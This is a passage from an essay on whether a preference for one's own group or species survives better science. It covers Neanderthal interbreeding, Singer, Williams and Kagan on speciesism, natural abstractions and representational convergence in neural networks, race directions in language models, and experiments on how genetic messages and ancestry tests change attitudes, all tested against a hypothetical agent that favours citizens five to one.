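Some intermediates did once live alongside modern humans. The Neanderthal and modern human lineages separated more than 400,000 years ago, but the two groups interbred when they met again. People whose ancestors lived outside Africa get about 2 per cent of their DNA from Neanderthals, and most Africans have a smaller amount. A jawbone about 40,000 years old, found in a Romanian cave, belonged to a man with a Neanderthal ancestor only four to six generations back. Living people have unusually little Neanderthal DNA on the X chromosome, which suggests that some male hybrids were less fertile.

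There is a good case for counting Neanderthals as the same species as modern humans under Mayr's definition, but they are a separate species under a definition based on distinctive traits, since their skulls are easy to recognise. Specialists who have read the same genomes still disagree about the species name because they disagree about which kind of separation matters.

The discovery also rules out one simple way to favour humans by descent. If the extra weight of 4 were proportional to the share of a person's DNA that comes from *Homo sapiens*, someone with 2 per cent Neanderthal ancestry would get 1 + 4 × 0.98 = 4.92, and someone with none would get 5. Hardly anyone who prefers humans to other animals would accept this. They evidently didn't mean purity of descent, but they had no need to say so before 2010, when geneticists first published a draft of the Neanderthal genome. Novembre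 notes that the ancient DNA complicates Lewontin's picture of race only slightly, because there is so little of it.

### What a preference for humans is for

Singer denies that species membership matters in itself. In *Animal Liberation* (1975) he compares speciesism, a bias in favour of one's own species, with racism and sexism. He argues that if a pig and a child feel equal pain, their pain matters equally. He still thinks it is usually worse to kill a being that is aware of itself and has plans for the future, which is true of most humans but not most animals. However, a newborn baby or an adult with a very severe cognitive disability may have less self-awareness than a chimpanzee. Singer argues that it is therefore inconsistent to cite mental capacities as the reason for experimenting on the chimpanzee but not on the human.

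The British philosopher Bernard Williams defended the preference in a lecture called *The Human Prejudice*, published in 2006. He agreed that humans have no special importance to the universe, but thought nothing else has any either, because there is no cosmic point of view from which to rank things. Humans can only ask what matters from their own point of view. Williams also denied that the preference resembles racism. Racists seldom offer "he is white" as a complete reason for helping someone and rely instead on the kind of false claims that McMahan described, whereas "she is a human being" is a complete reason that people understand at once.

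Williams then imagined benevolent, fair-minded aliens who know a great deal about human history and conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until they remove the humans. He thought that anyone who accepted the aliens' reasoning and helped them would have forgotten whose side they were on. Singer replied that people also ask "whose side are you on?" in wars and ethnic conflicts, usually to stop anyone from questioning the cause. Williams's argument seems to show that loyalty to humans is intelligible. But that may not be enough to justify it, since loyalty to a nation is equally intelligible, and a patriot could put the same question to the 5-to-1 agent's critics.

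Shelly Kagan, an American philosopher, thinks that both sides have misdescribed what most people believe. In *What's Wrong with Speciesism?* (2016), he argues that Singer hasn't shown speciesism to be a mere prejudice, but that few people are really speciesists. If an intelligent being with plans, friendships and a sense of its own future arrived from another planet, most people would agree that its interests counted as much as a human's. They favour persons, meaning beings with that sort of mental life, and until now every person they have met has been human.

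This leaves the problem of humans who aren't persons. Kagan suggests that people also give extra weight to anyone who could have been a person, such as someone whose brain was damaged at birth. But it is hard to say who that includes. McMahan has imagined a chimpanzee that gets a human level of intelligence from gene therapy. If the therapy existed, could every chimpanzee have been a person? The answer depends on which possibilities count, and people had little reason to decide that while nobody could change an animal's mind so drastically.

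A preference for humans might therefore be a preference for a line of descent, for certain capacities, or for fellowship, Williams's bond of a shared human life. At present all three apply to nearly the same beings, just as citizenship and shared ancestry applied to the same people in a village where everyone had both.

### Edited descendants and uploaded minds

Two hypothetical patients would separate them. The first is a woman whose ancestors edited their children's genes for thirty generations. She has a rich mental life, but she could not have children with anyone whose genes are unedited. The second is an uploaded mind, a program that copies the workings of one person's brain closely enough to think and remember as that person did.

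| What the preference tracks | Edited descendant | Uploaded mind |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to interbreed | 1 | 1 |
| Descent | 5, unless her lineage has split off | Unclear |
| The capacities of a person | 5 | 5 if it is conscious |
| Fellowship | Depends on her ties to other people | Depends on its ties to other people |

Suppose the northern clinic has three ordinary human patients and the southern clinic has ten edited ones. If the agent classifies patients by interbreeding, it favors the northern clinic by 15 to 10. If it classifies them by capacities, it favors the southern clinic by 50 to 15. Singer would give every patient equal weight and also favor the southern clinic, by 10 to 3. On a scale that rises with mental capacity, such as the one Kagan proposed in a later book, patients with greater capacities than ordinary humans might count for more than 5 each.

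Descent looks like the simplest standard, since the edited woman has human ancestors, but it depends on a rule about splitting. If everybody edits their children in the same way, there is still one lineage, though it has changed. If only some people do and the two groups stop interbreeding, the lineage has divided. Under a convention that the German entomologist Willi Hennig introduced, a species ends when it divides, and two new ones replace it. An agent that followed this convention strictly would conclude that *Homo sapiens* no longer existed. It would give the unedited patients a weight of 1 too, and the southern clinic would win by 10 to 3. Other biologists would let the unedited branch keep the old name, and the southern clinic would then lose by 15 to 10. It would be odd for the result to depend on which naming convention taxonomists prefer.

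An uploaded mind is harder to classify by descent. It comes from a human being, but it was not born and did not grow by cell division. Hull's idea that something belongs to a species by being part of its history could cover an uploaded mind if copying a brain's organisation counts as continuing the lineage. Biologists have had no reason to decide whether it does, because every organism they study develops from a parent's cells.

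Under a standard based on capacities, the difficulty is finding out which capacities the program has. If it is conscious and has plans and attachments, the agent should favour it as it would favour the person it came from. If it has no inner life, a cure does it no good, and the weight the agent gives it makes no difference. Researchers have no agreed test for whether a program is conscious. The standard also covers beings that many people who say they prefer humans never meant to include, such as an intelligent alien or a conscious machine with no human past.

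If fellowship is the standard, the answer would probably differ from patient to patient. A widow who talks every evening to her husband's upload may find it absurd to say that he has left the human race. She might feel nothing for the thousandth copy of a stranger, even though it had the same capacities and was made in the same way. The edited woman might live among ordinary people and mourn with them, or belong to a distant society that regards them as curiosities. Williams wrote about the loyalty of present-day humans to one another, and it isn't obvious how he would have extended it. The standard explains why people would hesitate over such cases, but an agent that needs a number can't get one from it without deciding how much shared life is enough.

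Better biology has thus created problems for racial preference even in typical cases, but for a preference for humans only in borderline ones. A typical member of a favoured race has no inherited racial nature, and the label, social position or genetic cluster that remains doesn't supply the reason people used to give for the preference. Discoveries about species haven't changed the fact that a typical human being has human parents, the capacities of a person and a place among other humans. The human species no longer has a sharp boundary, but almost nobody is currently a borderline case. That could change if people began to edit their descendants heavily or copy their minds. An agent that favours humans would then have to decide whether it had cared about parentage, capacities or a place among humans.

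## Would a more capable world model keep human group categories?

Medical researchers who no longer use race to explain genetic variation still need it to track how people treat one another. Similarly, a much more capable agent might still need nations and ethnicities to predict what humans will do, even if it found that they explain very little about human bodies.

### Predicting people who believe in nations

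Suppose an agent wants to know which travellers a border guard will stop, who will be called up if a war starts, and which football result will bring crowds into the streets of Oslo. The people involved sort one another by nationality, so the agent needs some record of how they do it. It would also have to update that record, since classifying people can change them.

In principle, the agent could simulate every atom in the guard instead. That would take an enormous amount of computation and produce a list of positions. To learn who had been stopped, the agent would still have to find a guard and a traveller in the list. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* makes a similar point about cannonballs, whose flight takes much less computation to predict with classical mechanics than with quantum mechanics. In *Value systematization*, Ngo expects even a superintelligence to have a hierarchical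 world model, with concepts at many scales.

The essay on alien concepts also discusses categories that people invent for a particular purpose, such as "pawn" in chess. Nobody would think of grouping those pieces of wood together without the game. But an alien who wanted to predict a player's next move would have to learn what a pawn was. Similarly, an agent might need the concept of citizenship to predict people who use it, even if the agent would never have invented the concept.

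### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth, in *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, makes a more general claim, which has four parts:

1. To form an abstraction is usually to summarise the information in one part of the world that matters far away from it.
2. These summaries can be very short compared with the world they describe.
3. Most human concepts are summaries of this kind.
4. A wide range of minds would arrive at roughly the same ones.

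If this is right, a capable agent would share many human concepts because they describe the world well, not only because it has to deal with humans.

Natural latents are an attempt to define such summaries exactly. A natural latent is a variable that accounts for what two sets of observations share and that an observer can work out from either set alone. Wentworth and Lorell give two reasons why different minds might settle on the same ones. First, any other variable that accounts for what the observations share must contain at least as much information, so a mind with limited memory has a reason to store the natural latent. Second, any other variable that an observer can work out from either set is a function of the natural latent, so a mind that often has incomplete evidence also has a reason to track it.

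Whether a natural latent exists can depend on how the observations are grouped. One roll of a loaded die reveals little about its bias, but 500 rolls give a good estimate, and so do the next 500. The bias is therefore close to a natural latent for the two batches. In a similar example, someone flips a biased coin 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same again. If every degree of bias was equally likely at the start, the first result has 1 bit of uncertainty, the same as a fair coin toss. Seeing the second batch of flips reduces that to about 0.058 bits.

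The general features of a nation do well by this standard. In the earlier example, 200 of the 1,000 people held the national passport, so two random samples of 500 would each show about 20 per cent holding it, give or take a couple of percentage points. A country's main language, its laws and what its schools teach would also be much the same in any two large samples of its residents. Different observers should therefore describe Norway in similar ways.

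Whether a particular person belongs to the nation is harder to infer. In the same example, 300 people had the national ancestry, and 120 of them also held the passport. An observer who knows nothing about a person has 0.72 bits of uncertainty about whether they hold the passport. Learning whether they have the ancestry reduces this only to 0.65 bits.

Suppose we divide everything observable about a woman into two large piles, each with some of her papers, recordings of her speech, and stories about her family and schooling. Either pile would probably show whether she was a citizen, where she grew up, and where her grandparents came from. A natural latent for the two piles would have to include all of these facts, not just her nationality. The theory of natural latents thus suggests that capable minds would agree on the separate facts about a person, but it doesn't imply that they would combine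 those facts into "compatriot" in the same way.

### What neural networks have in common

Researchers can partly test for convergence by comparing neural networks. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. One reason it gives is that each task a network learns rules out some ways of representing the world, so a network that can do many tasks has fewer left. In its comparison of 78 vision models, the more capable ones were more alike.

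They also used captioned pictures from Wikipedia to compare models trained only on images with models trained only on text. For each picture, they found the pictures that the vision model represented as most similar, did the same for its caption with the language model, and measured how much the two lists overlapped. Better language models matched vision models more closely, but the score only reached 0.16, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a major difference.

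Later tests have narrowed the claim. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) pointed out that larger networks can get higher similarity scores by chance. They estimated the chance scores by shuffling the pairs so that captions no longer matched their pictures, then corrected for them. After the correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 when similarity was measured with CKA, which compares the overall arrangement of the data. It stayed near 0.85 when similarity was measured by shared neighbours. They concluded that networks are coming to agree on which things are close together, but not on the distances between them.

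*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) argued that even this agreement is coarse. The original test used only 1,024 pictures, so the nearest neighbours often weren't very similar. When the researchers searched among 15 million, the overlap between a vision model's nearest neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. With more pictures to choose from, a vision model might match a car with another car in the same pose, while a language model matched its caption with one about the same model of car. The overlap stayed stable when the researchers compared the nearest 1% of the collection instead of a fixed number of neighbours.

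Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied that these studies disagree partly because some use stricter tests than others. The tenth-nearest picture out of 15 million is much closer than the tenth-nearest out of 1,024, so the larger test requires agreement on much finer distinctions. They also found that the correction for chance can remove the trend in overall similarity, because it is applied to the best match among many layers. When they compared fixed layers, the trend in CKA kept its direction. They regard overall convergence as an open question.

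Researchers also disagree about what causes the similarity. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence as overwhelming but finds no consensus on what networks are converging towards. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random settings were more alike (a CKA score of 0.864) than trained ones (0.612). It attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared architecture and data, and finds it mostly in how models process input, not in how they reason. The high score for untrained models may partly reflect the chance effect that Gröger and colleagues found in CKA.

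These results moderately support the idea that different systems will share broad categories. They give less reason to expect systems to share the distinctions that the 5-to-1 agent needs. Two models could both place Norwegians near each other but classify a naturalised citizen differently, one grouping her with people who share her citizenship and the other with people who share her accent.

The networks also learned from pictures people chose to take and sentences people wrote. If they all represent nationality, they may have learned it from people, and an agent that learned about the world in other ways might not represent it. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence as largely unexplored among models that predict the effects of actions, the kind an agent needs for planning.

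### Race and ethnicity inside language models

In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) looked for group categories inside three open language models, one each from the United States, France and China. They trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal state which racial or ethnic group a sentence was about, and it was right about 75 per cent of the time. The classifier gives each group a direction in the model's internal space, and the researchers could list the words most closely associated with each direction.

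In the French model, the direction for "Latino" was associated with Mexico, El Salvador, Colombia and Chile. In the American model, one of the neurons linked to "Asian" was associated with Chinese surnames, and one linked to "Black" with Jamaica, Trinidad and jazz. Hu and colleagues also compared clinical notes that stated a patient's race with notes that only hinted at it, for example by mentioning an interpreter or a country of origin. Notes that stated a patient was Black activated neurons associated with words such as "African", while the hints activated neurons associated with Haiti and the Caribbean. For white patients, the hints mostly activated neurons associated with Russia and its neighbours.

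These models therefore represent race and ethnicity, but apparently as overlapping clusters of labels, places, languages and stereotypes. If such a model preferred one group, it isn't obvious which part of the cluster it would prefer. The part researchers find can also depend on their method. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) describes a direction for race obtained by comparing sentences in African American Language with sentences in White Mainstream English. Moving a model along that direction may change how it represents a speaker's dialect as much as their race.

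An earlier study, *Asking without Telling* (2020), had a classifier sort its examples into subtypes without specifying the subtypes in advance. It found that two older language models, BERT and ELMo, distinguished persons from other named things, as linguists do, and large numbers from small ones, a distinction missing from the standard labels. Models can thus learn some human categories without anyone labelling them, along with others that nobody had thought to look for.

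### A finer or different division of people

A strong predictor might still divide people in ways that humans don't. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives three general reasons to expect unfamiliar concepts. First, there may be many equally good ways to classify the same things, and humans may have chosen theirs to suit their own needs and brains. Second, other concepts may be more useful for difficult predictions. Third, reality may be very unlike the human picture of it, so that a better model moves further from that picture. The essay suggests that the second and third reasons apply mainly to physics and mathematics, and that concepts of visible things, such as dogs and people, will probably stay recognisable, because there may be no better way to pick out dogs than by the features humans already use.

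An agent with a more capable world model might therefore keep the category "person" but not "compatriot". It might group people by household, commute and vaccination to predict an epidemic, and by age, debts and which friends they trust to predict an election. Nationality would be one of thousands of attributes it could use, and often not the most useful.

*Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay criticising Wentworth's hypothesis, argues that minds share concepts only when they have similar senses, surroundings, limitations and goals. The author says a tarantula would have no good concept of Bulgaria even if Bulgarians elected it president. The essay also describes a game on a grid of 36 black or white squares. One player scores points for making the top half black and the bottom half white, so a compact strategy needs the concepts "top half" and "bottom half". Another scores for a black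 centre and a white border, and needs "centre" and "border" instead. The players see the same grid and have the same memory, but they divide the grid differently because their goals differ.

A defender of the hypothesis replied in the comments that narrow agents like these may well use different concepts, but that the hypothesis concerns agents with very general abilities, which can pick up nearly all the natural concepts in their environment as they need them. Humans can't see infrared light or radio waves, but both became useful concepts once human science was advanced enough. The defender said it would be evidence against the hypothesis if agents with such general abilities failed to converge on the same concepts because their goals differed.

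The reply makes it likely that a very capable agent could understand nationality, but not that it would use nationality for most purposes. One reason to use a coarse category is to save memory, and a more capable agent would usually have more memory to spare. Suppose it records passport, ancestry, language and upbringing separately, each as present or absent, which gives 16 types of people. Even if people with all four must get a weight of 5 and people with none a weight of 1, there are still 2¹⁴ = 16,384 ways to assign weights of 5 or 1 to the other 14 types. The agent can reconstruct any human definition of "compatriot" from its records, along with thousands of definitions that no human has ever used.

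### Representing a category without dividing the world by it

An agent could represent nations only as part of what other people believe, as an atheist represents God. An atheist who wants to predict when churches will be full has to know a good deal about believers' idea of God, including what they think he commands, but does not need to share their belief. Similarly, an agent might record that a border guard regards a traveller as a foreigner, and use that to predict the guard's behaviour, without ever sorting travellers into compatriots and foreigners for its own purposes.

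This distinction complicates Ngo's point that a value is simpler if it uses concepts the agent already needs for prediction. He says it would be bizarre to value "doing what God wants" without believing in any gods. But an atheist still needs the concept of God to predict what believers will do, so a concept's usefulness for prediction isn't enough to make it a natural thing to value. It also matters whether the agent thinks the concept refers to something real.

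Citizenship, unlike God, needs only people's acceptance to exist, so star signs are a closer comparison. A sceptic can agree that someone born on 1 August is a Leo, and can use star signs to predict which horoscope a believer will read, but has no reason to consider them when deciding whom to hire or help. The comparison with God fits an inherited national essence better, because the agent would conclude that people believe in something that doesn't exist.

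The 5-to-1 agent and an impartial one could have the same world model. Both might know which patients are citizens, how the border guards will treat them and which newspapers will complain. Researchers who examined only the world models would find a detailed and accurate representation of nationality in both, but couldn't tell which agent favored citizens.

To find the difference, researchers could change what an agent believes about a patient's nationality and check whether its decision changes. They would also have to keep fixed what it expects other people to do. If the impartial agent believed that angry voters would close the southern clinic after two cures, it would fund the northern one by 3 cures to 2, and nationality would affect its choice even though the agent's values don't include it. Hu and colleagues tried the simpler intervention of reversing the effect of neurons linked to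 race. Some of the biased predictions changed, but substantial effects remained, so a category's influence may be spread too widely to remove by altering a few neurons.

If an ontological shift moves nationality from the agent's own description of people into its description of what others believe, the agent can keep its preference more easily than if the category had vanished. It could favour whoever other people regard as compatriots, but its loyalty would then depend on public opinion. Suppose the extra weight of 4 is multiplied by the share of the country that accepts a patient as a member, and that 60 per cent accept each of the three northern patients while nobody accepts the southern ones. Each northern patient then counts for 1 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.4, so the agent prefers the northern clinic by 10.2 to 10. If acceptance of the northern patients falls to 55 per cent, it prefers the southern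 clinic by 10 to 9.6, although nothing about the patients has changed. A patriot might reasonably object that loyalty never meant this, and the agent can't settle whether the patriot is right by knowing who believes what.

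## How people respond when beliefs about their group change

Researchers have studied people whose beliefs about a group changed, but nobody has yet observed the similar case of an advanced artificial agent revising its categories while it favours a group. Psychologists have told volunteers that an enemy group is more closely related to their own than they had thought, and sociologists have followed white nationalists whose DNA tests showed African ancestry. Most of this research concerns genetics, because many people believe that ethnic groups have an inherited nature.

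### Learning that an enemy is a relative

Kimel et al. (2016), in *Living in a Genetic World*, ran four experiments on hostility between Jews and Arabs. Participants read what looked like a news story about new genetic research, which described Jews and Arabs either as "genetic brothers" with strikingly similar DNA or as having strikingly different DNA. Geneticists have published evidence for both views. The researchers told participants that the study was about memory and disguised the key questions as distractions.

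In the first experiment, 123 Jewish and 57 Arab students in Michigan rated typical Jewish and Arab Americans on scales such as peaceful to violent. The researchers measured antipathy by how much worse a student rated the other group than their own. In the second, Jewish students played a reaction game against an invented opponent with the surname Mohammed, and chose how loud a blast of noise the opponent would hear after losing a round. Level 10 was about as loud as a fire alarm. The researchers analysed only the first choice, because players tend to copy their opponent after that. In the third, they recruited Jewish Americans online and also asked them whether Israel should negotiate with the Palestinians.

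| Participants analysed | Measure | Told "close" | Told "distant" | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 Jewish and Arab students | Antipathy | 0.95 | 1.39 | 0.032 |
| 113 Jewish students (of 131) | Noise level, 0 to 10 | 3.61 | 4.50 | 0.036 |
| 189 Jewish Americans (of 222) | Antipathy | 0.37 | 0.94 | 0.022 |
| The same 189 | Support for negotiation, 1 to 10 | 6.72 | 6.09 | 0.054 |

All four differences are in the direction the researchers predicted, but they are small. In the first two experiments, the choice of article accounted for about 3 or 4 per cent of the variation between people. Those who read about "genetic brothers" still rated their own group more favourably than the other group, so the article weakened their preference without removing it.

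The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two articles had the same effect, and psychologists usually want it below 0.05. These values are all fairly close to that threshold, whereas a reliable effect would usually produce some much smaller ones. A test of automatic associations also showed no effect in the first experiment, and in the second the article made no difference to how long students made the noise last.

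The third experiment included a control group, who read an unrelated article about television channels. Their support for negotiation averaged 6.08, close to that of people who read about genetic distance, which suggests that reading about genetic closeness caused the difference between the other two groups. Their antipathy averaged 0.63, between the other two groups and not clearly different from either. But tests across all three groups gave p-values of 0.072 for antipathy and 0.082 for negotiation, so neither result was significant by the usual standard.

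For the fourth experiment, the researchers approached 184 Jewish Israelis on commuter trains. Participants who read that Arabs and Jews were genetically close thought the two peoples no more similar than the control group did, so Kimel et al. combined these two groups. Compared with the combined group, people who read that Arabs were genetically distant supported compromises for peace less, by 0.88 points on a six-point scale (p = 0.006). They were also more willing to exclude Palestinian citizens of Israel from politics and to accept harm to Palestinians for military ends. Reading about genetic difference may therefore harden attitudes in Israel, but the experiment provides no evidence that reading about closeness softens them there. Perhaps Israelis already assumed that the two peoples were related. If reading about difference does harden attitudes, that supports Edwards's warning against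 basing equality on biological similarity.

The Israeli p-values are smaller, but the researchers analysed only 93 of the 184 people. Most of the others had failed to complete two simple sentences about the article. Many passengers were on the phone or listening to music, so it was reasonable to check that they had read it. But the check came after they had seen the article, so if one version put off more readers than another, the people left in each group may have differed from the start. Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of any of the four experiments.

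In the first experiment, students also rated African Americans, whom neither article mentioned. These ratings were about the same whichever article the students had read (p = 0.809). A sample of 180 could miss a small effect, but the result suggests that students became warmer towards the group they now saw as relatives rather than towards outsiders in general. The 5-to-1 agent could change in the same way. Suppose it learns that the southern patients' nation is closely related to its own and raises their weight from 1 to 2. It now prefers the southern clinic, by 20 to 15, although it is no more impartial towards the rest of the world than before.

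Kimel et al. changed what participants believed about Jews and Arabs, but not the categories. Anyone can say "they are our relatives" in the old vocabulary, so by the rough test described earlier, learning this isn't an ontological shift.

### Messages about all of humanity

A message about all humans, rather than one group, may improve attitudes to more people. *Easy way to fight prejudice?* (Dolan, 2025) describes three experiments by the psychologist Kangning Du and colleagues, one with 123 students in New Zealand and two with 93 and 150 people in the United Kingdom. Some participants watched an 11-minute video explaining that all humans share 99.9 per cent of their genes and that genetics doesn't support racial categories. The others watched a video about music and children's brains. In all three experiments, attitudes to "people all over the world" and to Americans improved more among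 those who watched the genetics video.

In both sets of experiments, people became warmer towards whoever the message described as related to them. Du and colleagues' results are therefore better evidence than Kimel et al.'s for the widening that Singer called the expanding circle. But participants answered quiz questions about the video's main points and then repeated the questions about foreigners they had answered before watching it, so some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. New Zealanders and Britons also have no conflict with Americans like the one between Jews and Arabs. The video didn't change how far participants accepted inequality between social groups.

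The shared feature can be religious rather than genetic. *Abrahamic Family or Start-Up Nation?* reports two studies in Israel in which messages about similarities between religious traditions showed some potential to reduce prejudice. In the first study, a message about equal rights under the state may have increased prejudice among Muslims. The paper suggests they reacted defensively because the message stressed the state's Jewish character.

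People can also change how they explain group differences without changing how they feel about the groups. In *Exploring people's thoughts about the causes of ethnic stereotypes*, some participants read about how scientists can assess a person's ancestry from their genome, and others read about how alike human genomes are. Those who read about ancestry were more likely to think that genes underlie ethnic differences, but both sets of participants felt equally warm towards other ethnic groups.

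### Lessons about genetic variation

Lessons in genetics come closer to an ontological shift, because they can change what students think a race is. Students often greatly overestimate how much races differ. *Towards a More Humane Genetics Education*, by Donovan, Semmens and colleagues, cites a study of 135 students at well-off schools around San Francisco, who thought that 43 per cent of genetic and physical differences lay between racial groups. Donovan and colleagues teach that the genetic figure is 4.3 per cent.

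In the first trial, the researchers randomly assigned 166 eighth and ninth graders to spend a week learning about either human genetic variation or climate variation. The genetics lessons changed how much variation students perceived between races, and this reduced what the researchers call cognitive forms of prejudice, meaning beliefs about races, such as stereotypes, rather than feelings of dislike. The team got similar results in two computer-based trials, one with 176 adults and one with 721 high-school biology students.

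Other genetics lessons have had the opposite effect. Kampourakis and Fux describe two earlier experiments by Brian Donovan, with 43 and 135 students, in which textbook passages that used racial labels seemed to strengthen the belief that races differ by nature. Such passages may say, correctly, that a certain disease is more common in one racial group. Students who don't know how much people vary within each group can easily take this as an example of a much larger difference between groups. An agent's group preference might likewise depend on which facts it learns first.

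These trials show that better information can weaken the beliefs people use to justify a racial preference, but not that it makes people impartial. A student who no longer thinks races differ in ability may still want members of his own race to do better than others.

### Evolution and comparisons with animals

People who accept human evolution have also had to give up a sharp division between humans and other animals. In 2022, the psychologist Stylianos Syropoulos and colleagues published *Bigotry and the Human–Animal Divide*, which examined whether people who accept evolution are less prejudiced, using surveys of about 60,000 people in 45 countries and smaller online samples. In the United States, people who doubted human evolution tended to have more racist attitudes and to be more hostile to immigrants. The researchers found similar patterns in Eastern Europe, Israel and a group of Muslim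 countries.

One possible explanation is that people who see themselves as similar to animals also draw weaker boundaries between human groups. Perceived similarity to animals accounted for part of the association between accepting evolution and being less prejudiced, even after the researchers controlled for religion and politics. But the researchers didn't change anyone's belief in evolution, so the results don't show what would happen to a prejudiced person who became convinced of it. Something in people's upbringing that the surveys didn't measure could lead them both to accept evolution and to be less prejudiced.

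Experiments suggest that the direction in which people compare humans and animals affects their moral concern. In a 2012 paper, *When Closing the Human–Animal Divide Expands Moral Concern*, Brock Bastian and colleagues had some people think about how animals are like humans and others about how humans are like animals. Only the first comparison increased moral concern for animals. In the last of their three studies, it also increased concern for marginalised groups of people.

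The two comparisons describe the same similarity but start from different standards. Saying that animals are like humans may lead people to extend their high regard for humans to animals, while saying that humans are like animals gives people less reason to regard animals more highly. The direction could also matter to the 5-to-1 agent. It would prefer the southern clinic to the northern one whether it raised everyone's weight to 5 or lowered everyone's to 1. But suppose it could instead spend the money on a concert hall that it scores at 12. With the raised weights, the southern clinic would score 50 and the agent would fund it. With the lowered weights, the clinic would score only 10 and the agent would fund the concert hall.

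### From blood to DNA

Essentialism, the belief that members of a group share a fixed inner nature, has survived large changes in biology. Kampourakis and Fux explain this with a theory by the psychologists Douglas Medin and Andrew Ortony. In this theory, people assume that something inside the members of a category makes them what they are, but don't need to know what it is. They can therefore identify this essence with whatever the experts of their time suggest, such as blood in one century and DNA in another.

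In one experiment in Brazil, researchers told adults and young children about a calf that grew up among pigs and never saw another cow. Both groups mostly expected it to become a cow. The researchers then added that a doctor had replaced all the calf's blood with blood from the pig that raised it. Most of the children now expected it to become a pig, while the adults still said it would be a cow. The children had apparently taken talk of shared blood literally and concluded that changing the calf's blood changed its essence.

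Many adults think about ethnicity in a similar way. The anthropologist Francisco Gil-White asked members of an ethnic group in Mongolia about a child of Kazakh parents whom a Mongol couple had adopted as a baby. The child had learned Mongol customs and grown up without meeting a Kazakh, but participants tended to say the child was Kazakh.

Belief in an essence of this kind is hard to eliminate. Suppose an agent gives a weight of 5 to anyone with "the national essence, whatever that turns out to be". If it learns that the essence isn't in the blood, it can look in the genes, and if it isn't there either, somewhere else. The agent would treat everyone equally if it concluded that there is no essence, but it might never do so.

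DNA tests provide convincing material for filling the gap. Kampourakis and Fux describe a set of 12 markers that researchers used to sort people by continent. One variant makes up 96.4 per cent of the copies at its place in the genome in the African samples and 0.6 per cent in the European ones. If being African meant having that variant, some Africans would not count as African and a few Europeans would. Another study of genomes from around the world found no variant carried by everyone in one major region and by nobody elsewhere.

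Even news of mixed ancestry can strengthen belief in essential racial differences. The sociologist Jo Phelan and colleagues gave 145 people a text about ancestry tests, which said both that mixed ancestry is very common and that a DNA test measures racial ancestry. These readers held the belief about as strongly as 148 others who read that race is a genetic reality, and both groups held it more strongly than the 94 people who read nothing. A test result of 10 per cent African ancestry may weaken the idea of racial purity, but it also implies that "African" is something DNA can measure.

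### A randomised trial of ancestry tests

*Do genetic ancestry tests increase racial essentialism?* (Roth, Yaylacı and colleagues, 2020) reports the first randomised trial of how getting their own ancestry results affects people's beliefs about genes and race. The trial recruited white Americans who had never taken an ancestry test but were willing to. The final sample had 377 people who took tests and 425 who didn't. Everyone answered nine questions about genes and race at the start and again about 11 months later.

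On average, the ancestry tests made no detectable difference to essentialist beliefs about race. Essentialism scores went from 0.469 to 0.463 among people who took the tests and from 0.468 to 0.473 among those who didn't. Of those tested, 61 per cent were told of non-European ancestry they hadn't known about, but Roth and colleagues found no sign that this affected their beliefs about race.

The average may hide two opposite effects. Roth and colleagues divided people into four levels of genetic knowledge, based on whether they knew that DNA is in every cell of the body and that more than half of human genes are identical to those of a mouse. After a test, scores fell by 0.040 among people with high knowledge (p < 0.001) and rose by 0.058 among those with no knowledge (p = 0.026). Scores didn't change significantly among people at the same two levels who hadn't taken a test.

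The decline among people with more knowledge is the more reliable finding. It remained when the researchers used only two levels of knowledge, while the rise among the others, which came from only 21 people, disappeared. The researchers didn't assign knowledge at random, so people who knew more genetics may have differed in other ways, such as being more open to new ideas. The trial measured beliefs about race, so it can't show whether anyone came to care more or less about people of another race.

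Customers who buy ancestry tests are often selective about the results. Kampourakis and Fux report that Wendy Roth and Biorn Ivemark interviewed 100 Americans who had taken tests. The results had changed the racial or ethnic identity of 36 per cent of them. Most of these people added a new identity and kept the old one. They tended to choose identities that made them distinctive or that other people would accept. *Genomic research, publics and experts in Latin America* found something similar when Colombians imagined surprising test results. They mostly accepted that the scientists might be right, but tried to fit the result to what they already knew about their families.

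### White nationalists and unwelcome results

White nationalists have more to lose from a surprising ancestry test result, because it may exclude them from the group they value. Many of them discuss their results on Stormfront, an internet forum founded in the 1990s by Don Black, a former Ku Klux Klan leader. Its members are supposed to be wholly European and not Jewish. The sociologists Aaron Panofsky and Joan Donovan studied what happened when members posted results that seemed to break this rule.

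According to Scientific American's *White Nationalists Are Flocking to Genetic Ancestry Tests*, a team searched about 12 million posts for terms such as "DNA test" and "23andMe", a testing company. The team selected 70 discussions in which 153 users had posted results. HuffPost's *White Supremacists Are Using Genetic Ancestry Tests for a Creepy Purpose* (2017) reports that 53 of these users were happy with their results, 49 were confused or disappointed, and 51 made no comment. None of them renounced their beliefs in response.

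Other members usually tried to help a disappointed user. *How white supremacists respond when their DNA says they're not 'white'* (Akpan, 2017) counts 2,341 replies to the results. Some members rejected the test altogether, saying they trusted family records more or accusing the testing companies of taking part in a Jewish conspiracy. Others proposed what Panofsky calls the mirror test, in which people judge their race by looking at themselves.

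More often, members accepted that the test had measured something but reinterpreted the result. Akpan reports that 1,260 replies, more than half the total, offered an educational or scientific explanation. A common one was that a small percentage of non-European ancestry was a statistical error. Craig Cobb, who had tried to create an all-white town in North Dakota, made this claim on television when a test put his African ancestry at 14 per cent. He then took a test from another company. Some Stormfront users uploaded their data to several websites to find one that gave a whiter result.

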